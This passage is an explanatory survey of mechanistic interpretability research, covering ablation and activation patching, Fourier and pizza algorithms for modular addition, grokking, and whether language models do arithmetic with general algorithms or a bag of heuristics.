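# Telling heuristics from general algorithms inside language models, with and without a known correct algorithm

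## What do circuit, algorithm and heuristic mean here?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it and the operations that transform them. Training adjusts a network until its outputs fit a large body of examples, and nobody writes the procedure it ends up using. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) remark in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns.

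A network that answers correctly may follow a general algorithm, which works for every input of that kind, or it may combine heuristics, rough rules that cover most of the inputs people try. Researchers have often concluded that networks use heuristics, and they have been most confident in arithmetic, where they know the right answers and several correct ways to get them. How much does the conclusion that a network has no general algorithm depend on having a known correct algorithm to compare it with? When no correct algorithm is known, as in open-ended language, can researchers instead rely on causal abstraction (checking whether a network and a simpler algorithm respond alike to matching interventions), performance on altered inputs, or compression?

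### What a transformer computes

Most of today's language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or numbers, and each model divides text in its own way. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for looking inside such models, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The smaller Llama3-8B has one token for each whole number up to 1,000. It therefore receives the prompt "226 - 68 =" as four tokens, with 226 as a single token rather than three separate digits.

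The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Researchers call the running total at a token's position the residual stream. If h₀ is the starting vector, the state after layer *n* is

h_n = h₀ + (everything the attention heads and MLPs of layers 1 to *n* have added),

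leaving aside some rescaling steps. Because the parts combine by addition, a researcher can single out one part's contribution, delete it or swap it for another, and let the rest of the network run as usual.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the current position. In "226 - 68 =", the model has to produce the answer at the "=" sign, and information about 226 and 68 can reach that position only through attention heads.

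The other kind of part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the current state. The MLP multiplies the neuron's fixed vector by this number and adds the result to the stream. A neuron whose activation is high whenever some pattern is present therefore pushes the state in the same direction each time, which makes it a natural place to look for a simple rule. Barez and colleagues warn that reading neurons this way can mislead because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, though researchers disagree about how common this is.

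After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. The model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. It gets "226 - 68 =" right when it gives "158" a higher logit than any other token.

### Circuits, and three ways to probe them

A circuit is the subset of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invent a circuit with only two components for a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Real circuits are much messier, and according to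 Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

**Ablation** removes a part's contribution to see what depends on it. For example, setting the Nobel head's output to zero makes "Prize" lose its lead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice. If a part's output is normally around 5, then 0 is an unusual value, and the damage may come from that rather than from losing the part's contribution. Many researchers therefore use mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what differs between them.

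Ablation can also understate a part's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which contribute little until another head is ablated and then replace much of its effect. In one measurement they cite, the backup restored about 70 per cent of the missing effect, so the ablation showed only about 30 per cent of the original head's contribution.

**Activation patching** replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. In a simple example from Lincroft and colleagues, the experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal values. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which normally yields "Rome", but overwrites the value at one layer and one position with the saved one. If the output changes to "Paris", that value carried the information about which landmark it was, and if the output stays "Rome", the information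 was somewhere else.

The parts that patching finds depend on the pair of prompts. Patching between the Colosseum and the Louvre finds parts that handle the landmark, while patching between the English sentence and its Italian translation finds parts that handle the language. Patching doesn't find parts that handle only what the two prompts share. The results also depend on the direction of copying. In the Nobel circuit, if the second prompt is two random words, copying values from the intact run into the random one tests whether a part is sufficient to bring "Prize" back. Only the neuron is sufficient, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" missing. Copying from the random run into the intact one tests whether a part is necessary, and this finds the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words.

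**Faithfulness** measures how much of the behaviour a proposed circuit accounts for. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and sees how well the remainder performs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the score as

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated).

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on a task when intact, 0.1 with every part ablated, and 0.7 with only the circuit running. The circuit's faithfulness is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. The same paper also measures completeness, which is how much of the performance remains when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model is kept. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. If faithfulness is high and completeness is well above 0, the network probably has another route to the same answer outside the circuit.

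This kind of check is necessary because an explanation can look plausible and still misdescribe the computation, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes. But the faithfulness score depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites 2024 work by Miller and colleagues in which faithfulness changed substantially with the ablation method.

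Even when a circuit has a faithfulness of 1, researchers know only where the computation happens. The same few hundred neurons might hold a list of memorized answers, a digit-by-digit procedure or a set of rough rules. To find out which, researchers have to work out what each part does, which is much easier when the task is small enough to understand completely.

### Clock arithmetic

Modular addition is such a task. Eight hours after 7 o'clock, a twelve-hour clock shows 3, because 7 + 8 = 15 and the clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as (7 + 8) mod 12 = 3. In general, the inputs are two whole numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a fixed whole number called the modulus, and the answer is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*.

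There are *p*² questions, 144 for the clock, and each has one right answer. A researcher can therefore test a network on every question, which is impossible for ordinary addition because it has infinitely many. The wrapping also defeats some of the obvious shortcuts. On a clock, large numbers need not give large sums (11 + 11 gives 10), and knowing only one of the two numbers doesn't narrow down the answer, since every hour remains equally likely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and worked out in full the procedure the networks had learned, which turns addition into rotation about a circle.

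### Three ways to answer "226 - 68 ="

Subtraction in a large general-purpose model is less clear-cut. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "226 - 68 =" as its running example and mostly tests numbers from 0 to 300. At least three quite different mechanisms would produce the correct answer, 158.

A stored subtraction table has one row per question. For whole numbers from 0 to 300 with no negative answers, it needs 45,451 rows. The row for 226 − 68 doesn't help with 227 − 68, and a question that wasn't in the training data has no row.

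Column subtraction works through the digits from right to left. To compute 226 − 68, we start with the ones column. Since 6 is smaller than 8, we borrow ten and get 16 − 8 = 8. The 2 in the tens column is now a 1, so we borrow again and get 11 − 6 = 5. One hundred is left, so the answer is 158. The same steps work for numbers of any length. A model that receives 226 as a single token would first have to recover its digits, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that split numbers into digits might work differently from the ones they studied.

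A model can also produce 158 by combining partial rules, without a stored row for the answer or a procedure for subtracting. An even number minus an even number is even, so one rule raises the logits of all even answers. Another raises the logits of all answers from 150 to 180. Sixteen numbers satisfy both rules. A third rule, for numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, narrows these to 152, 158, 164, 170 and 176. A fourth, for numbers that leave remainder 4 when divided by 7, leaves only 158 satisfying all four. The rules' contributions add up in the residual stream, and 158 ends with the highest logit.

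These four rules are made up, but they resemble rules found in a real model. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that activates strongly on subtraction prompts whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those answers. They also found rules based on parity and remainders, applied sometimes to the answer and sometimes to one of the two starting numbers. They concluded that a "bag of heuristics" like this accounts for most of the model's accuracy, rather than a robust algorithm or memorization.

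The remainder rules in the made-up set use clock arithmetic. For 226 − 68, the remainders on division by 7 are 2 and 5, and counting back five from 2 on a seven-hour clock gives 4, the remainder of the answer. Remainders for 2, 3 and 7 together identify a number uniquely within any stretch of 42 consecutive numbers. If a network applied these rules without error, and also had range rules covering every possible answer, it would never get a subtraction wrong within those ranges. So the presence of partial rules does not by itself show that a mechanism falls short of a general one. That depends on how completely the rules cover the inputs and how reliably the network applies them.

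### Which answers are right, and how to reach them

The reference function and the reference algorithm are separate standards of comparison. The reference function is the correct output for every input in a stated domain, whatever procedure produces it. For subtraction, it is *a* − *b*. A reference algorithm is a known step-by-step procedure that computes the reference function, and one function can have several. For example, column subtraction and counting up both compute *a* − *b*. Counting up from 68 to 226 takes 2 to reach 70, 30 more to reach 100 and 126 more to reach 226, so 226 − 68 = 158.

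Brain researchers have long made this distinction. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, illustrated it with the Fourier transform, a mathematical operation that splits a signal into waves. A digital computer and an arrangement of lasers and photographic plates can both perform it. They use different algorithms, but the same theory describes what they compute. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of teaching notes, gives Marr's later example of a cash register. The theory of addition specifies what the machine computes, the algorithm adds the rightmost digits first and carries, and wires and transistors do the physical work.

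For a neural network, the two standards require different evidence. Researchers can tell from outputs alone whether the network matches the reference function, provided the domain is small enough to test completely. To identify the algorithm it uses, they need ablation, patching and a close study of its parts, because two networks with perfect scores may work quite differently. A mismatch with every textbook algorithm doesn't prove that a network relies on rough rules, since it may have a correct procedure that nobody has written down. Researchers also have to state the domain, because a complete table for numbers up to 300 matches the reference function on that domain but fails at 301.

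### A cheap rule that is good enough

In most fields, calling a method a heuristic is not a criticism. *Heuristics, History of* (Hertwig and Pachur, 2015) traces the word to the Greek for "to find out" and defines a heuristic as a simple but useful method that typically ignores some of the information or searches only some of the possible solutions. Early AI programs for chess and theorem proving needed heuristics because an exhaustive search would have taken far too long. In psychology, heuristics are the shortcuts people take in judgement. From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky linked these shortcuts to systematic errors. From the 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer and others replied that a shortcut suited to its environment can outperform an elaborate method.

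Hertwig and Pachur report a comparison that supports that reply. It covered 19 sets of real-world data, with questions such as which of two cities has more homelessness. A heuristic called take-the-best checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first that separates the options. When the methods had only 3 to 10 examples to learn from, take-the-best was more accurate than linear regression and another standard statistical method, both of which used all the clues.

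People also use partial rules in arithmetic, even when they could calculate the exact answer. *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems* describes experiments in which participants rejected 6 × 4 = 23 faster than 6 × 4 = 22, apparently because an odd number could not be right.

In interpretability, "heuristic" more narrowly means a simple rule that often gives or favours the right answer but does not match the reference function over the whole domain. No formula gives a city's homelessness rate from a few clues, so take-the-best can't be compared with an exact procedure there. Subtraction does have an exact procedure, so a researcher studying how a model solves problems like 226 − 68 can check a rule against the function across the domain and find the inputs where they differ.

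## How do researchers know which algorithm a small network uses for modular addition?

Working through rotation-based addition by hand, with the modulus of 113 that Nanda and colleagues used, makes it easier to judge the evidence that their transformers add this way.

### Addition as turning

If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, each step of 1 is a turn of 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19. Adding 70 and 60 then means starting at 0, turning 70 steps, and turning 60 more. The total of 130 steps is more than a full turn and ends at 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113, so wrapping around doesn't need a separate rule.

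A network can store a pointer's position as two numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle. The Fourier algorithm uses such pairs at several frequencies. At frequency 1, 113 steps take the pointer round the circle once. At frequency 45, each step is 45 times as large, so the same 113 steps take it round 45 times. At frequency *k*, the angle of each step is *w* = 2π*k*/113, where 2π is a full turn.

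The first step of the algorithm replaces *a* with cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* with cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). Because there are only 113 possible inputs, the network can store these values in its starting vectors. At frequency 1, 70 lies at 223.0 degrees, with cosine −0.731 and sine −0.682, and 60 lies at 191.2 degrees, with cosine −0.981 and sine −0.193.

The second step combines them, using two identities from school trigonometry:

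cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

For 70 and 60, this gives a cosine of 0.586 and a sine of 0.811, the point at 54.2 degrees. The number 17 lies at exactly that point, although the calculation never subtracts 113.

The third step scores every candidate answer *c* from 0 to 112:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

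The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. Since cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers for each candidate, the network's last layer can compute the score directly as a weighted sum. The second step is harder because it multiplies two values that both depend on the input.

At frequency 1, the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998, almost as much as 17. A small inaccuracy anywhere in the network could reverse their order, so the last step adds the scores from several frequencies. The waves all peak at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

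| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 45 | Both added | Frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.998 | −0.80 | 0.20 | −1.97 |
| 22 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 1.96 | −0.98 |
| 33 | 0.63 | −0.69 | −0.06 | 2.59 |

Frequency 45 gives 18 a low score but 22 almost the same score as 17. The last column uses the five frequencies of the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, weighted equally. The highest-scoring wrong answers are then 33 and 1, which score about 2.4 below 17.

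### Finding the algorithm in a trained network

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on prompts of the form "*a* *b* =". They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the other 70 per cent for testing. Tom Lieberum, one of the team, noticed early on that the values inside such a network rose and fell periodically as the input numbers increased, which suggested looking for waves.

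They therefore applied a Fourier transform to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to measure how much of each frequency they contained. A modulus of 113 has 56 distinct frequencies, but the starting vectors contained only six in substantial amounts, and the later parts of the network used five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five, reproduced the map from neurons to logits with an error below 0.55 per cent of its size.

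If the network uses this algorithm, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) should appear in the neuron activations, along the directions that the last step reads. These waves explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance along those directions. The team then fitted the logits for every pair and every candidate answer, about 1.4 million numbers, with a weighted sum of the five predicted waves. The fit explained 95 per cent of the variance.

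A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the ablations are stronger evidence. The team measured their effect on the loss, which training minimizes and which falls as the network gives the right answer more probability. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When the team removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent. It should have risen if the waves merely resembled what the network was doing, but the remainder behaved like noise. When the team instead deleted only the ten directions from the neuron activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

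This analysis required a lot of prior knowledge. The researchers could run every possible input, knew the correct answer for each, and knew the trigonometric identities that turn addition into rotation. They weren't given the algorithm, but once they saw waves, they could explain them with a textbook formula.

### Grokking

The same network also showed grokking, a puzzling behaviour that Power and colleagues had reported in 2022. Early in training, it answered every training question correctly but got nearly all the test questions wrong. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its test accuracy rose rapidly to almost 100 per cent, which makes the learning look sudden from the outside.

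Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to build progress measures, quantities that change steadily before the sudden improvement. To compute restricted loss, they keep only the key frequencies in the logits and measure how well the network does. To compute excluded loss, they remove only those frequencies and test on the training data. The removal should barely affect a network that has memorized its answers.

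The two measures divide training into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorizes the training data, and excluded loss falls along with the ordinary training loss. From 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, so the network is increasingly relying on the waves, but test loss stays flat. Test loss drops between 9,400 and 14,000. The team calls this last phase cleanup and attributes it to weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks weights that do little to reduce the training loss. The wave circuit solves the task with smaller weights than the memorized answers need, so weight decay removes the memorized answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks did not grok. With enough training data, test loss fell without the delay.

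During the middle phase, the network would have failed a test of its answers even though a general mechanism was already forming. But the team could compute both progress measures only after training had ended, because they use the key frequencies of the finished network.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks always learn the procedure above, which they named the clock. Using 59 as the modulus, they compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with a version whose attention weighted all positions equally for every input. Both reached perfect accuracy, but the second could not use attention to multiply and computed its answers in another way.

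Its method, the pizza, also starts with numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 10 + 6 all make 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie inside the circle in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs that sum to 4 have their midpoints on this line through 2 and 8. Every other sum has its own line, and together the lines divide the disc into slices. To find the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, because twice 2 is 4 and twice 8 is 16, which is also 4 on the clock.

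Averaging needs only addition. For the doubling, the network can use absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Two neurons of the usual kind, the ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, are enough to make an absolute value. The two procedures then produce different scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

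The extra factor is a weakness because it is zero when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, with their midpoint at the centre. On the twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so a single pizza can't distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10. Networks solve this by combining several circles, since two numbers that are opposite at one frequency are not opposite at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent. It was 91.4 per cent with three circles and 100 per cent with six. The ordinary transformer reached 100 per cent with three.

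The extra factor also lets researchers identify a network's procedure from its outputs, because the logit of the correct answer depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are in a pizza but not in a clock. The team's measure, distance irrelevance, groups all pairs by *a* − *b*, takes the average spread of the correct logits within a group, and divides it by their spread over all pairs. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. A second measure compares how the logits respond to small changes in the first input and in the second. These responses are symmetric in the pizza but generally not in the clock. The constant-attention network scored 99 per cent for symmetry and the ordinary one 33 per cent.

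The team could move networks from one procedure to the other by varying how much of the attention mechanism they left in place. The change was fairly abrupt, and wider networks needed more of the attention mechanism before they switched to the clock procedure. Some networks seemed to mix the two.

This sorting covers only the networks that arranged their numbers in clean circles. About a third of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy did so, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or in looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left analysing those to later work. All of these networks compute the reference function, but the paper does not identify an algorithm for most of them.

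Even the division between clock and pizza is in dispute. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons rather than at the logits. They grouped the neurons by frequency and plotted each group's combined values for every pair of inputs. If a transformer with ordinary attention had already added the angles by this stage, as the clock requires, the points should form a circle. They formed a filled disc, the shape of the pizza, in hundreds of networks the team trained and in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

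That conclusion depends on a simple model of the neurons that treats each one's input as a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, with no product of the two. The model fits well in these experiments, but the outputs of the two kinds of network still differed in the way Zhong and colleagues measured. The disagreement is mostly about the multiplication in the middle of the computation. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues had verified that step only by listing the MLP's outputs for all inputs, without explaining how the neurons produced them.

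### From numbers to permutations

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks that involve combining operations from a group. A group is a set of operations in which any two combine into another in the set, each can be undone, and one changes nothing. The turns of a clock hand form a group. So do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, though the order of the rearrangements affects the result.

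Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for the elements combined. The network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate *c*. If *c* is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. For clock turns, the matrices describe rotations and the diagonal sum is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

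The researchers tested this on a network that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in its logits. One assigns +1 to rearrangements produced by an even number of swaps and −1 to those produced by an odd number, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. Keeping only those two parts of the logits reduced the loss by 70 per cent, much as with addition. However, networks from different training runs differed in which representations they learned and in what order. The paper concludes that networks share general principles but not particular circuits.

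*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and concluded that they build their answers from cosets instead of multiplying matrices. A coset is a certain kind of subset of a group, such as the 24 of the 120 rearrangements of five objects that move the first object to third place. Knowing whether the answer is in a particular coset rules out some possibilities, and enough facts of this kind leave only one.

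Two teams had studied the same task and disagreed about the algorithm, although both had run ablations and found good numerical fits. Each had searched for structure from its own branch of group theory, one using a list of representations and the other a list of subgroups. A third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), found that both explanations left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained. It combines the two explanations and supports the combined account with proofs about the networks' accuracy. The proofs succeeded for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks for which they failed turned out not to fit the account.

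### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and cosets are versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which is also why the remainder rules in the subtraction example worked. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder defines a coset, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

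A prime modulus such as 113 doesn't divide into smaller cycles in this way, so the paper introduces approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that are close together at a given frequency. At frequency 45, five steps make 225/113 turns, just under two full turns. Numbers five apart therefore end up next to each other, and 7, 12, 17, 22 and 27 form a cluster. This is why 22 scored so well at frequency 45 in the table above. A neuron tuned to 17 at that frequency also responds strongly to 12 and 22, but not to 18. At frequency 14, the nearest neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different cluster, and 17 is the only number in all of them.

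How many frequencies does a network need? If it draws *m* of them at random for a modulus *n*, McCracken and colleagues prove that the correct answer leads every other by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, as long as

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a modulus of *n* = 113, a probability of 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough. A modulus of 1,000 needs seven, and a modulus of a million needs thirteen. In trained networks of several designs, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. A single frequency can work in principle, but its margins are so small that networks rarely end up with only one frequency.

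McCracken and colleagues compare their result to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures, which change the instructions the machine carries out but not the general plan. This seems a fair description of what they found, but a plan loose enough to include clocks, pizzas and cosets gives less detail about any one network. Researchers also have no agreed rule for deciding when two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They propose to count two explanations as equivalent if all the networks that could implement them are equivalent too, and they estimate this by comparing the networks' internal representations, without spelling out either explanation.

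Networks can use the same algorithm but spread it over different numbers of neurons, so that number doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 31 with different learning rules, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes. All the networks that grokked used the same Fourier computation, and the team checked that none used the pizza algorithm. The first layer relied on the equivalent of 154 of its 256 neurons with a standard rule and 254 with a modified rule. Test accuracy was 99.8 and 97.6 per cent respectively.

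### Neurons that are individually wrong

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how individually inaccurate neurons combine to produce a correct answer. Their network had no attention and a single layer of 512 hidden neurons, and they mostly used a modulus of 23. After training, each neuron's weights followed a wave of one frequency. Neurons with the same frequency had evenly spread phases, meaning that their waves peaked at evenly spaced points along the circle.

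For inputs *x* and *y*, a neuron with phase φ adds to the logit of candidate *j* an amount proportional to

cos²(*w*(*x* − *y*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*x* + *y* − *j*)) + 2cos(*wj* + 2φ) + cos(*w*(*x* + *y* + *j*) + 4φ)].

The first term in the square brackets is the familiar score, which peaks at the correct answer. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase. When neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases, their errors cancel in the total, while the first term adds up because it is the same for each of them. He and colleagues call this a majority vote.

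The factor in front, which is related to the one that weakens the pizza algorithm, doesn't cancel. It leaves two false peaks, at 2*x* and 2*y*, each half as high as the true one, even when the phases are perfectly spread. For 70 + 60 mod 113, the false peaks are at 27 and 7. The correct answer still has the highest peak for every pair, and training can make its lead as large as necessary by scaling up the weights.

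The proof assumes neurons that square their input, an equal number of neurons at every possible frequency, and exactly balanced phases. The trained networks used ReLU neurons and met the other conditions only approximately. To justify assuming squares, the team replaced a trained network's ReLUs with squares or absolute values without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, but it fell to chance when they used cubes. The assumption that neurons are spread equally over all frequencies is harder to apply to other designs, since Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five frequencies.

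This network looks much like a bag of heuristics when its neurons are examined one at a time, since each favours a number of wrong answers along with the right one. He and colleagues could show that the neurons' total gives the right answer for every pair of inputs because they had a formula for each neuron and knew all the correct answers.

### What researchers had to know beforehand

The Fourier transform reveals a simple pattern in these networks because their task is addition on a circle. An earlier study found no such pattern for multiplication with a prime modulus. The networks seemed to use all frequencies at once, as if they had learned something messier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the way the researchers had ordered the numbers. With modulus 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 leave remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 corresponds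 to a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which gives 5, the same remainder as 12 divided by 7. Arranging the numbers by exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition on a circle, and the networks looked messy because the numbers had been analysed in the wrong order. A researcher who didn't know this number theory could easily have concluded that the network had no tidy algorithm.

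In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive the Fourier waves from the training data, pointing out that He and colleagues assumed them from the start. For a fixed first number *x*, every second number *y* has the answer *x* + *y*, so the table of questions and answers amounts to a shift by *x* places. Shifts of different sizes share the same eigenvectors (patterns that a shift only multiplies by a constant), and these are the Fourier waves. Under an approximation that holds while the weights are small, each wave grows or decays independently during training. The team made a similar prediction for XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit, and found the predicted frequency in experiments. Their method needs the reference function, or at least a large sample of it, but no reference algorithm. It is limited to two-layer networks and to operations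 regular enough for the algebra to work.

The work above covers networks trained on one small task. However, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, reuses a single addition mechanism for sums, months and weekdays.

An experiment with networks that get almost everything wrong shows most clearly how much difference a known algorithm can make. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with 256 hidden neurons to add modulo 97 and deliberately falsified some of the answers in the training data. With 30 per cent of those answers false, the networks scored 0.40 per cent on unseen questions, below the 1 per cent expected from guessing. Swaroop then read off the frequency and phases of the strongest wave in each neuron's weights and built new networks from these alone, replacing the actual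 weights with ideal waves. The new networks scored 95.8 per cent on average over 15 runs.

The result was similar for networks trained on correct data when training was stopped just after they had memorized it. These networks got none of the unseen questions right, while their idealized versions got 85 per cent. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has.

There is good evidence that the idealized networks' accuracy came partly from structure in the trained weights. The same procedure applied to random weights gave a network that performed at chance, and in the trained networks the phase of a neuron's output was close to the sum of its two input phases, as the algorithm requires. But much also came from the procedure, which gave every neuron a perfect wave of the same strength, set the biases (constant offsets) to zero and discarded everything else in the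 weights. When Swaroop kept the strengths and biases that the networks had learned by the time they memorized their data, accuracy was between 37 and 63 per cent, depending on how many answers in that data were false. With tanh neurons, which have a different response curve and a slightly different relation between phases, the idealized networks got less than 1 per cent right even though the trained ones had learned the task.

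The failing networks' weights contained most of the frequencies and phases that the algorithm needs, but also enough other material to make the answers wrong, so it goes too far to say that these networks were already running the algorithm. Swaroop could separate the useful parts from the rest only because earlier work on modular addition had established what the finished weights should look like.

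## Why was arithmetic in language models called a bag of heuristics, and does the verdict hold?

In October 2024, Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. They studied four large general-purpose models without giving them extra training in arithmetic: Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the older open models Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Other teams, working partly on the same models, have reported that they add using waves, much like the Fourier algorithm in small networks. The two sides' measurements are mostly consistent, but the teams disagree about how to describe the neurons they measured.

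### From a prompt to 3,200 neurons

Nikankin and colleagues tested all four operations and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. They then patched the model's parts one at a time. For "226 - 68 =", they might overwrite the output of one attention head with its output on "21 + 17 =" and see whether the model moved from 158 towards 38. If *r* is the original answer, *r*′ the answer to the other prompt, and P and P* the probabilities before and after patching, the part's effect is

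E = ½ × [(P*(*r*′) − P(*r*′)) / P(*r*′) + (P(*r*) − P*(*r*)) / P*(*r*)].

A patch that doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158 therefore has an effect of 1.

In Llama3-8B, very few attention heads had much effect. Three heads serve all four operations, each copying one part of the problem (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the position of the "=" sign. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. The MLPs at the "=" position do most of the remaining computation. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, but it included every MLP in the model, so this score mainly shows how few attention heads the task needs.

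To find where the answer appears, the team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the answer from the model's internal state. The probes succeeded only at the "=" position and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The team then patched single neurons in the later layers. For each operation, the 200 most important neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough for high faithfulness. This is 3,200 neurons per operation. On average, the neurons that two operations share make up 54 per cent of all the neurons that either one uses.

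### Matching neurons to rules

The team drew a map for each neuron, with the first number on one axis, the second on the other, and the activation shown as colour. Many maps had patterns that a person could recognize. For example, the map of the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 had a diagonal band.

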